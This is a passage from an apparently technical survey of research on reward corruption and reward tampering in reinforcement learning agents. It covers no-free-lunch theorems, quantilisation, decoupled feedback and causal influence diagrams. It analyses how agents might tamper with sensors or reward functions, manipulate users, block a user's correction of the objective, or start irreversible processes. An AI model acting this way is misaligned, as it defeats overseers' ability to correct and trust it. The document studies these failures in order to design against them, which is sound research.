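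The rule requires B and C to agree already in every state where the sensors are sound. Otherwise, honest actions fail the test too. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B, using a few states that the designer knows to be honest. Each state supplies one equation per reward level, so the designer needs at least as many states as the number of utility functions divided by the number of reward levels. In the toy model, with ten utility functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states were enough. With a million utility functions and the same seven levels, the designer would need more than 140,000 states. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether approximate agreement would be enough, and how to extend the result to an agent that acts more than once.

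The theorem also assumes that the agent plans with a finished transition model, B(s | a), and the proof does not show that this model is correct. If B did not predict that some action breaks the sensor, that action could pass the test. Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with them.

The choice of candidate utility functions also matters. A function that equates utility with observed reward fits every reading, however the agent obtained it, and gives the agent a direct incentive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter admit only functions that do not depend on the condition of the sensors, though they suggest that giving the others a low prior probability might be enough.

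### The corrupt-reward decision process

Sensors also fail when nobody intends them to. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They model such cases with a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, which has six components:

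(states, actions, possible rewards, T, Ṙ, c)

T is the transition function, and Ṙ is the intended reward function, which Everitt and colleagues call the true reward. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The corruption function c works as in Kumar and colleagues' later model, except that the action plays no part:

R̂(s) = c(s, Ṙ(s))

where R̂ is the observed reward. In the shower, c turns every reward into 1. The model doesn't distinguish between gaming and tampering. Everitt and colleagues also apply it to a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again, and lost every race. There c raises the observed reward on the loop, although the cause is a badly chosen score and the sensor works.

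T, Ṙ and c are fixed, but the agent knows only the class M of possible combinations. It always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by *regret*, the amount of intended reward it loses through not knowing which combination it faces:

Reg(μ, π, t) = (best expected intended return in μ over t steps) − (expected intended return of π in μ over t steps)

where μ is one particular environment and π is the agent's policy. The worst-case regret Reg(M, π, t) is the largest regret that π has in any environment in M.

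### Two worlds with the same readings

If the class M allows every intended reward function and every corruption function, then for every policy π, every starting state and every t,

Reg(M, π, t) ≥ ½ · max Reg(M, π′, t)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Even the best policy can therefore do no better than halve the worst-case regret of the worst one. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after older results on optimisation.

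A case with two states shows why it holds. At each step, a robot chooses between the shower and the kitchen. It always reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Two worlds produce these readings:

- In the honest world, the intended reward is 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and the sensor reports it correctly.
- In the reversed world, the intended reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen, and the sensor swaps 0 and 1.

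Whatever the robot does, it sees the same readings in both worlds, so any policy behaves the same way in both. Suppose the robot spends k of its t steps in the shower on average. Its intended return is k in the honest world and t − k in the reversed one. A robot that knew which world it was in would collect t, so the regret is t − k in the honest world and k in the reversed one. These add up to t, so at least one is t/2 or more. Since no policy can have a regret above t, this is the bound in the theorem. A robot that tosses a coin at every step has a regret of exactly t/2 in both worlds, which is the lowest worst-case regret possible.

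The general proof pairs every environment with a mirror image in which each intended reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function changes to keep the readings the same. A policy's regrets in the two environments add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Applying this to the environment with the largest gap gives the theorem.

Both environments in a pair have the same transition function, so the bound applies even to an agent that knows T completely. The robot can know how to get to the shower without knowing whether it should be there. In Hutter's example of the irrevocable first action, the agent can at least learn from the rewards afterwards which environment it is in, whereas here no experience can reveal the mistake. The forum post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the related point that when the agent cannot observe rewards at all, the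 problem becomes learnable only under certain assumptions about the reward function.

### Why careful inference is not enough

A Bayesian robot would not treat the two worlds as equally likely. It might consider honest sensors more common than reversed ones, and if so it would do well wherever that belief was right. Everitt and colleagues therefore asked how such an agent fares when corruption is rare and the environment is easy. They made these assumptions:

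- The designers may have made some states safe, meaning that the readings there are always correct. At most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in a state as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have an intended reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth 0.5 or more.

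They compared an agent that maximises expected observed reward with one that maximises expected *intended* reward and uses its readings only as evidence. They prove that, with n risky states of which at least two may be corrupt, there are classes of environments that satisfy all these assumptions and in which both agents' worst-case regret per step approaches

1 − 1/n

With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a maximum reward of 1. Suppose the ten states have reward readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting them all, the agent settles in the one it thinks best, say the one that reads 1.0. It would see the same readings in a world where that state is really worth 0.1, the state that reads 0.1 is really worth 1, and the other eight readings are correct. Only two states are corrupt in that world, yet the agent loses 0.9 at every step and never finds out. A different prior might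 lead it to prefer another state, but that state would be the bad one in some other world with the same readings. The argument fails only for priors that leave the agent with no single preferred state.

The proof uses a single transition function, which the agent knows. It concerns the worst case, so a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior could still do well on average. But designers who could write down an accurate prior over sensor faults would already know a lot about which readings to distrust. The 2016 agent avoided this problem only because Everitt and Hutter assumed that its sensors were accurate by default.

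### Choosing at random among good-enough options

Both Bayesian agents fail because they settle on a single favourite state, which may be corrupt. *Quantilisation* avoids this by picking at random among options that look good enough. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for agents whose utility function leaves out something their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market but whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash.

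In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. A high threshold δ makes each honest option better, but leaves fewer honest options to outnumber the corrupt ones. Under the assumptions above, at least (1 − δ)N of the N states pass the threshold, and at most q of them are corrupt. The expected intended reward per step is then at least

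δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N))

This is largest when δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the average regret to

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the best threshold is about 0.97. At least 31 states pass it, at most one of them is corrupt, and the regret is at most about 0.06. With one corrupt state in 25, the bound on regret rises to 0.36.

The agent does not need to know the transition function in advance, since it finds its way by exploring. But the theorem requires an environment where exploring is harmless, because the agent visits every state, including the corrupt ones, and must always be able to leave.

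Adding randomness to an ordinary learner does not have the same effect as quantilising. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that occasionally acts at random usually ends up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. A quantilising agent chooses between the two states rather than among the actions, so it picks each state with probability one half.

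Few real tasks let an agent earn high reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues also define a version that chooses among policies. These policies must get their reward from different states, because otherwise the agent might choose at random among many routes to the same state, such as the shower. The resulting bound is weak when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states. The procedure also estimates the value of every fixed policy, which makes it impractical.

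### The gridworld experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler version on a board of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. The board also had one, two or four goal tiles that gave 0.9 each. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. At each step, the agent could move in one of four directions or stay put.

They compared the quantilising agent with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. One version took a random action 10 per cent of the time. The other, "softmax", chose actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. Their average intended reward per step was:

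| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 throughout, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent's observed reward was similar, between 0.84 and 0.98, but it earned far more intended reward. Its intended reward varied between runs, with standard deviations from 0.18 to 0.45, because runs that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost none.

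No tile has a reading between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds admit the same tiles. The agent is defined to pick each of these equally often, so it should average about 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 on the three boards. The results with two and four goal tiles are close to these averages. With one goal tile, the results for the two higher thresholds are far below 0.45, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain why. The experiment illustrates the benefit of random choice, but it does not test the regret bound, because the boards violate the bound's assumption that high rewards are common.

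### Where the safe options come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be safe, while a hard search for the best apple might select only bad ones. The heap stands for a "trusted" distribution from which the agent picks, and the paper then asks where such distributions are supposed to come from.

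Everitt and colleagues' agent chooses at random, with equal probability, among the states that pass the threshold, so their guarantee depends on how rare corrupt states are. Corrupt states may well be rare when the problem is a shower that fools the sensor, but they can be common when tampering has lasting effects. If the state includes a reward program with two settings, one of which always gives the maximum reward, then up to half of all states are corrupt, and the bound allows a regret of 0.91. Everitt and colleagues hope that tampering policies will be relatively rare, because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. They also expect tampering to yield much more reward than policies that don't tamper, in which case the threshold must be low enough to admit those policies.

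Designers could instead have the agent learn what is normal from a person they trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses a related form of restraint, KL regularisation, which penalises an agent for straying from a learned imitation of a trusted policy. This protection is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where a careful Bayesian imitator has too little data to rule out actions that the trusted person would never take. The imitator must give those actions some probability, which a reward-maximising agent can exploit. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward also tend to have short descriptions, and an imitator that favours simple explanations is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour.

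### Feedback about somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the shower distorts the sensor, the agent has no readings from elsewhere to correct the false ones. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered *decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in state s receives a reading about some other state s′. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

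Suppose that at most one of the two rooms distorts readings. In each room, the robot gets a reading of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. Either value could be false only if both rooms were corrupt, so the robot can trust them. An ordinary learner gets a reading for a room only while in it. After reading 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, it can rule out only that the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. Both rooms might still be worth 0, or both might be worth 1.

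Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the entire intended reward function in finite expected time if at most q states are corrupt and, for every state s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from a state known to be safe, or
- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

In the latter case, a majority vote gives the right answer, because at most q of the 2q + 1 or more readings are false and all the correct ones agree. The Bayesian agent that maximises intended reward failed badly before, but its average regret now falls to zero over time.

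In both theorems, the agent learns the transition function by experience, which requires that it can get from any state to any other. Learning may be extremely slow. The proof's upper bound on the expected exploration time is 4 · D · A^(2D) · N³ steps, where N is the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. For a 5-by-5 board with five actions, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. An agent that explored systematically would need far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

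Several proposed ways of teaching agents provide this kind of feedback to different degrees. A story can describe almost any situation, and the agent can hear it from many places. A supervisor can evaluate the agent's behaviour after the agent has returned to a laboratory with reliable sensors. Everitt and colleagues think both methods can realistically meet the conditions.

They are less confident about *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the agent infers the reward function by watching a person act. A person's actions in one place are mostly informative about places within easy reach. In their counterexample, a robot in one of two states always sees the person choose the action that favours staying there, yet the person stays only half the time. The person may like it there but have unreliable control, or may be trying to leave and succeeding half the time while the robot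 misperceives the action. Nothing the robot can observe distinguishes these explanations. If the second is true but the robot considers it less likely, the robot stays in the wrong state forever. Ignorance of the transition function does matter here, because if the robot knew how reliably each of the person's actions worked, the frequency of departures would show which action the person was really taking.

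Majority voting relies on the assumption that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the feedback is about. A supervisor who is consistently wrong about showers will be wrong about them whichever room the agent is in, so more readings only make the agent more confident in the error. Everitt and colleagues suggest analysing such errors under different assumptions. They also leave open what happens when the agent is unsure which state it is in, and when its actions can change the corruption function, as when it builds a delusion box.

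Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe how an agent might defeat decoupled feedback over time. Suppose a learned model of the reward at first penalises any attempt to corrupt its training data. An agent that plans far ahead may accept the penalty and keep supplying false data until the model gives high rewards for whatever the agent does. Making the model learn more slowly reduces this risk but also slows honest corrections. Uesato and colleagues later turned decoupled feedback into a training algorithm and tested it on Kumar and colleagues' REALab platform.

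### Simplicity does not identify what people want

Watching people avoids the reward sensor, but human behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what they want, because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and confusion. The observer sees only the policy

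π = p(R)

and has to work out both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π and the transition function perfectly, so further observation of the person's behaviour cannot help.

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner outputs that policy whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted reward readings therefore also applies when an observer infers a person's reward function from behaviour. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with that behaviour gives the observer's choice at least half of the largest possible regret.

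A natural reply is that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair (p, R). Suppose a person always walks to the kitchen. At least three explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person wants exactly the actions they take, and chooses each one perfectly.
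- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always makes the worst possible choice.

Any planner p and reward R that explain the behaviour can generate π, by applying p to R, so their program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of these explanations consists of π plus a few lines of code, so it is close to this minimum. The opposite of a sensible explanation is nearly as simple as the explanation itself, because reversing the sign of R and having the planner reverse it back adds very little code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

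These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that an explanation most people would accept is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. Such an explanation would have to specify details like how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if this conjecture is false, the problem of opposite goals remains. Using a measure of simplicity that also penalises long running times does not seem to help.

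People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn by observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. An artificial observer would need some too, just as the agent in the corrupt-reward process needs its designers to say which states are safe or how many can be corrupt.

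The process that produces a decision may provide further evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer could distinguish them by looking at the steps of her reasoning, if the observer could tell where she is estimating the cards and where she is reading Bob's behaviour.

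## 2018 to 2021: causal diagrams and tampering with the reward function

The earlier proofs about self-modification and false readings each dealt with one kind of agent, so a designer who changed the objective needed a new proof. Between 2018 and 2021, Everitt, Hutter and several colleagues looked for a quicker test. They drew the agent's situation as a graph of what influences what, and asked which goals the graph's shape rules out, whatever the numerical values. They used these graphs to analyse an agent that can change its own reward function, and to compare objectives that remove its reason to do so.

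### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Round chance nodes stand for events, square decision nodes for the agent's choices, and diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when it decides. Following the arrows never leads back to the same node.

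Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and earns utility when the user clicks. Its choice affects the clicks by two routes:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The designers want the algorithm to use the direct route, by choosing posts that suit the user. The route through the user's opinions lets it manipulate the user instead, because a user it has stirred up may click more predictably.

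They define an *instrumental control incentive* to make this precise. The agent has such an incentive on a node X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U, with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U]

where U is total utility and d is a hypothetical decision. Only the effect of d on X enters the left-hand side; the direct effect of the agent's actual decision stays in place. In the example, the user still sees the post that the algorithm chose, but holds the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the algorithm's influence on opinions matters to its utility.

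They prove that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive of this kind on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. For the "only if" half, suppose there is no such path. Then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so the two expectations are equal for any probabilities attached to the diagram.

The "if" half is much weaker. Although a missing path rules out an instrumental goal, a path that is present shows only that some set of probabilities that fits the diagram produces an incentive. Another set may not. For example, a particular user may click on the same posts whatever he thinks about politics. The diagram would still contain the path through his opinions, but the algorithm would gain nothing by changing them.

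The agent may still change X even when there is no such path. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The user's opinions then no longer lie on a path to utility, so the algorithm has no incentive to steer them. The posts it recommends may still change those opinions as a side effect, and the definition doesn't cover side effects, even when every optimal policy has them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later used the same definition to study "delicate" parts of the state.

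The analysis needs some refinements for agents that act repeatedly. If every path from X to utility passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing X only by learning something from it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates such incentives for information from incentives for direct control. Everitt and Hutter call an incentive a tampering incentive only if it is for direct control and the agent can act on it. They also delete the information link from an observation to a decision if the observation cannot improve that decision. This happens when the observation is statistically independent of all the utility that the action can still affect, given the action and everything else the agent observes.

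The 2021 theorem covers a single decision, but the diagrams for reward tampering contain one at every time step. Everitt and Hutter therefore present most of their results as claims read from the diagrams and supported by arguments. The method also requires the designer to know which arrows belong in the diagram. If the designer omits one by mistake, the diagram may rule out an incentive that the agent has.

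### A reward function inside the world

Everitt and Hutter's model, which Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined them in revising, splits the full state of the world at time t into a proper state Sₜ (the ordinary facts) and a reward parameter Θₜ (the setting of the implemented reward function). The observed reward is

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

In the gridworld, Θₜ consists of two numbers, each shown as a tile on the board:

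Rₜ = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

Initially θ_diamond is 1 and θ_rock is −1, which is what the user wants. Whenever the agent steps on one of the tiles, the corresponding number switches between 1 and −1. So the agent can step on the rock tile once and then fill the goal area with everything it can find.

An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't contain the split between Sₜ and Θₜ. In a sorting plant, for example, each delivered rock might give a reward of −1 until a worker pulls a lever that starts a crusher, after which each rock gives a reward of 1. With a suitable layout, the plant has the same states, transitions and rewards as the board, so the same policy is optimal in both. But pulling the lever is part of the job in the plant, whereas stepping on the tile is tampering on the board.

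Once someone has labelled Θ, the diagram contains two kinds of route from the first action to reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The user cares about the stones and rarely about the tiles, so the user wants only the route through S₂. A standard reinforcement learning agent counts both routes. Everitt and Hutter conclude that it *may* therefore have an incentive to tamper with its reward function. One exception is a function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

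Some illustrative arithmetic, which does not come from their paper, shows how much depends on the details. Take a board with one diamond and two rocks and an episode of 20 steps. An honest agent delivers the diamond at step 8 and earns 13. A tampering agent first makes a detour of d steps to the rock tile, then delivers the diamond at step 8 + d and the rocks at steps 11 + d and 14 + d. For detours of up to seven steps it earns

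(13 − d) + (10 − d) + (7 − d) = 30 − 3d

Although the causal diagram is the same in both cases, tampering gives the agent more reward than not tampering if the detour takes five steps, for a total of 15, but not if it takes six, for a total of 12.

### Scoring the future with the present function

At time t, a standard agent chooses its policy to maximise the expected value of

R(Sₜ; Θₜ) + R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

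where m is the last step. Current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and Hutter trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, replaces every later setting with the present one:

R(Sₜ; Θₜ) + R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₜ)

Since Θₜ is already fixed when the agent chooses its action, the agent cannot raise this sum by changing the reward function's later output. On the board, an agent that plans to switch the rock tile still counts each future rock as −1.

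To compute the sum, the agent must be able to query the reward function, so it has to know which part of the state is Θ. On the board, the designer can give the agent the reward formula and point out the two tiles.

A designer may prefer the agent to keep optimising the *initial* reward function. The agent then has to remember that function, and its memory is part of the world and can change. Everitt and Hutter therefore treat this design as optimising the current memory of the initial function, which leads to much the same analysis.

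Using the present reward function creates another problem, called time-inconsistency. If the tiles are set to reward both rocks and diamonds until some step and only diamonds afterwards, the agent may carry rocks into the goal area and then spend time removing them. The agent chooses each action using the reward function in force at that moment, so it behaves like a series of agents with different aims. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways of planning in this situation.

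A *TI-unaware* agent ignores the problem (TI stands for time-inconsistency). At each step it does the following:

1. It reads the current setting Θₜ.
2. For every policy, it simulates the future states on the assumption that this policy will choose all its later actions.
3. It adds up the rewards that R(·; Θₜ) gives those states.
4. It takes the first action of the best policy, then starts again at the next step with whatever setting is in force by then.

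A *TI-aware* agent plans backwards from the end of the episode. It first works out what an agent would do at the last step in every possible state and under every possible setting of the reward function. It then moves back one step at a time, treating later choices as fixed and scoring their results with the setting in force at the step it is considering. At the present step, it knows how it would act later if its reward function changed, and it evaluates those actions with its present reward function.

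In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter drew the same contrast in terms of how an agent evaluates a policy π. The aware agent evaluates π by considering what would happen if it adopted π now and something might alter its policy later, whereas the unaware agent considers what would happen if it followed π forever. The two agents closely resemble the realistic and ignorant agents of 2016.

The TI-aware agent has a reason to care about its reward function even though the changed function no longer scores its future:

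A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

Here R₃ is the reward that the *first* setting, Θ₁, gives to state S₃. A different setting at step 2 would lead to a different action, which could lower R₃. The agent therefore protects its current reward function, even if that function is wrong.

The TI-unaware agent believes that A₂ will serve Θ₁ whatever happens to Θ₂. Given that belief, seeing Θ₂ would not help it choose A₂, so the information link from Θ₂ to A₂ can be removed, which also removes the path. The agent therefore has no motive to change or protect its reward function. This works only because its belief is false. Everitt and Hutter draw separate diagrams for the world and for the agent's beliefs about it, and they warn that a learning agent might acquire accurate beliefs by accident. They suggest that SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may be naturally TI-aware, while Q-learning,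 which assumes the best action at every later step, may be naturally TI-unaware.

### Three arrows that must be absent

The argument for the TI-unaware agent requires the reward function to be private, uninformative and state-based. Each condition rules out a particular connection between Θ and the rest of the diagram, and real systems can violate any of these conditions.

*Private* means that nothing in the proper state reacts to the setting of the reward function, so there is no arrow from Θ₂ to S₃. Everitt and Hutter note that this condition can fail in "open-source" games, in which the players read one another's code. Suppose a trader will give a diamond only to an agent whose program provably rewards it for keeping agreements. An agent that wants only diamonds then gains by rewriting its reward function, because doing so gets it a diamond, which the original function rewards. The path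 A₁ → Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃ doesn't pass through any later action of the agent, so an agent that ignores future changes of aim still has this incentive.

The reward function is *uninformative* if its setting gives the agent no useful information beyond what it can already see. For example, a warehouse robot's manager might hear that the east aisle is about to flood and lower the reward for parcels stored there. The new setting is evidence of the flood, and the robot could use it to place parcels better even by its *old* function, so the information link from Θ₂ to A₂ has to stay. The robot is then no longer indifferent to the revision and has a reason to cause it, though in Everitt and Hutter's terms this is an incentive for information, not for tampering.

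The *state-based* condition requires that the current reward function depend only on the proper state when it scores the future. The causal diagram must have no arrow from a later setting Θₖ to the reward that the current function assigns at step k. A cautious designer could easily violate this condition by penalizing every step on which the reward program differs from its original version. The agent would then have a direct reason to preserve the program and would resist the designer's own corrections.

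A penalty for *standing on the tiles* has a different effect because the agent's position belongs to the proper state, so the condition still holds. The agent keeps off the tiles but is indifferent to the user changing the settings by some other means. Everitt and Hutter suggest a penalty of this kind for the gridworld but leave open whether anyone can specify one reliably for a more complex environment.

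### One diamond and two rocks

The board with one diamond and two rocks shows how the three agents differ. The intended reward is always diamonds minus rocks. The figures below are again illustrative arithmetic, not experimental results, and give the reward per step once an agent has finished moving stones, assuming the goal area has room for all three stones.

In one case, the reward function starts out correct (1 for a diamond, −1 for a rock) and nobody intervenes. In the other, it starts out wrong (1 for either), and the user tries to correct it before any rock has reached the goal area. The standard and TI-aware agents can prevent the correction.

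| Agent | Correct start: observed | Correct start: intended | Wrong start: observed | Wrong start: intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| TI-aware | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| TI-unaware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From the correct start, the standard agent switches the rock tile and delivers all three stones. The program's reward is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. The two current-reward-function agents deliver the diamond and leave the rocks outside.

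These two agents behave differently when the initial reward function is wrong. The TI-aware agent predicts that the corrected function would make it leave the rocks outside, which would make it lose 2 reward per step under its present function. It therefore keeps the user away from the tile, and the result is the same as for the standard agent. The TI-unaware agent accepts the correction and then pursues the right task.

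But its good results depend on when the correction arrives. If it arrives after all three stones are in place, and the rocks are stuck against a wall where the agent can't push them out, both observed and intended reward stay at −1.

They also depend on the layout. Everitt and Hutter point out that a TI-unaware agent will walk straight across the reward tiles if they lie on its shortest path. Starting from the correct function, the outcome depends on which tiles it happens to cross once on its way to the stones:

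- If it crosses only the rock tile, it goes on to deliver everything, for an observed reward of 3 and an intended reward of −1.
- If it crosses only the diamond tile, both stones now count as −1. It leaves the goal area empty and gets 0 on both measures.
- If it crosses both, it delivers the two rocks and keeps the diamond out. The observed reward is 2 and the intended reward is −2, which is worse than deliberate tampering achieves.

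The TI-aware agent would walk round the tiles in each case, since it predicts what would happen if it stepped on them. An agent that protected its reward function from accidents but accepted corrections would avoid both failures, though it would need some way to recognise which changes come from the user.

### The diamond machine

Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly *corrigible* if it has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep the user's means of correction working, and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes to the world or itself that the user might later object to. TI-unaware agents are only weakly corrigible.

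Their example is an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Its current reward function counts diamonds. The agent understands the user well enough to predict that he wants a million diamonds, that more would harm him, and that he will change the reward function once there are a million. It starts the process anyway. The agent accepts the change when the user makes it, but by then neither of them can stop the process.

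The agent already predicts both the harm and the user's reaction, so better knowledge of the environment would not have prevented this. These predictions do not change its choice, because the function it uses to evaluate the future gives each extra diamond a positive value. A TI-aware agent with the same function would also choose to start the process. It would have an additional reason to do so, since an unstoppable machine would keep producing diamonds after the agent's own aims had changed.

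As with the tiles, the designer could make the reward function penalise irreversible processes. The designer would then have to anticipate those processes, or keep the function accurate enough to mark such plans as bad before the agent carries them out. An agent that is uncertain what its user wants, and expects to learn more, has its own reason to wait, as later work on uninfluenceable learning explains.

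### When the agent doesn't know how the world works

So far the agent has had a perfect model of how its actions change the world. Everitt and Hutter call the extension to unknown transition functions straightforward, and their diagram for an ordinary Markov decision process shows why. In it, a hidden node Θᵀ represents the unknown facts about how the world changes, such as how slippery the floor is. This node has an arrow into each later state, but none into the decisions because the agent cannot observe it.

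For a current-reward-function agent, the same step changes the objective to

E[ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₜ) | history, π ]

where the expectation now also runs over what Θᵀ might be. The later settings of the reward function still don't appear in the sum, and Θᵀ by itself creates no new route from them to reward. A TI-unaware agent that knows little about the floor may plan badly, but it has no more reason to tamper than one that knows everything. To this extent the extension is indeed straightforward.

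It requires a further arrow to be absent, namely any arrow from Θᵀ to the later settings of the reward function. Nor may the two have a hidden common cause. If Θᵀ does influence Θ₂, the setting becomes a clue to how the world works. The agent can use the clue when it chooses A₂, so the information link between them has to stay, and the path

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

returns even for the TI-unaware agent. An agent that already knew Θᵀ would have nothing to learn from the setting, and the same arrow would do no harm. The assumption of a known environment therefore conceals this problem.

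A small calculation, again only an illustration, shows the size the effect can have. A robot can fetch a diamond by a ramp, which earns 10 if the ramp is dry and 0 if it is slippery, or by the stairs, which earn 6 either way. Both conditions of the ramp are equally likely. The user, who inspects the site, revises the reward function with probability 0.9 if the ramp is slippery and 0.1 if it is dry. If the robot learns nothing, the ramp is worth 5 on average, so it takes the stairs and expects 6. If it can see whether the user has revised the function, it does better:

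- No revision (probability ½) means that the ramp is dry with probability 0.9, so the ramp is worth 9.
- A revision (probability ½) means that the ramp is probably slippery, so the robot takes the stairs for 6.

The average is 7.5. Under its present reward function, the robot should give up as much as 1.5 in reward to get the user to inspect the site and decide. It might do this by asking, or by causing an alarming accident if that meant giving up less reward.

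The extra arrow is plausibly absent in the gridworld, because stepping on a tile switches it by a fixed rule that has nothing to do with how stones slide. The assumption looks much less plausible when people revise the reward function because of what they learn about the world, which is the usual reason for revising one. It can also fail when the reward program runs on a machine subject to the same unknown influences as everything else, such as heat or a faulty network.

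The difficulty is easier to see in Everitt and Hutter's more general model from 2018. Their agent has a probability distribution over a class of possible environments, which need not include the true one. A single unobserved node stands for the environment it is in. When they place the agent inside its world, the environment also determines how likely the agent's policy is to be altered after each action. If the agent is uncertain both about how the stones move and about how it will itself change, one hypothesis covers both, and evidence about either will normally be evidence about the other. This seems the more natural description for an agent that starts with little knowledge, and in general it contains the forbidden connection.

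Gaps in an agent's knowledge also affect the two forms of planning differently. A TI-aware agent can protect its reward function only from dangers it has discovered, and an unfamiliar tile may change that function while the agent explores. A TI-unaware agent never needs to predict how its reward function will change, so gaps in that part of its model give it no motive to tamper, but they do not make it more careful either.

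Everitt and Hutter consider it safe to learn a model of the state transitions, but not to learn a model of the reward from the observed signal, as many planning agents do. Such a model can look much like query access to the present reward function until the agent has walked over the tiles a few times. An accurate model will then predict that switching the rock tile and delivering rocks brings a high reward, and an agent that plans with it will prefer to tamper. The present reward function does not predict this, however much experience the agent gathers, because it evaluates stones in the goal area regardless of the reward a changed program would give for them.

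## 2012 to 2021: tampering with what the reward function sees

Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent gains nothing by changing its reward program, but it can still gain by feeding the program false data. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed making the agent's utility depend on its beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. He was responding to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, but his proposal also applies to this problem. Everitt and Hutter later analysed the idea with causal diagrams.

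### Utility defined on a model

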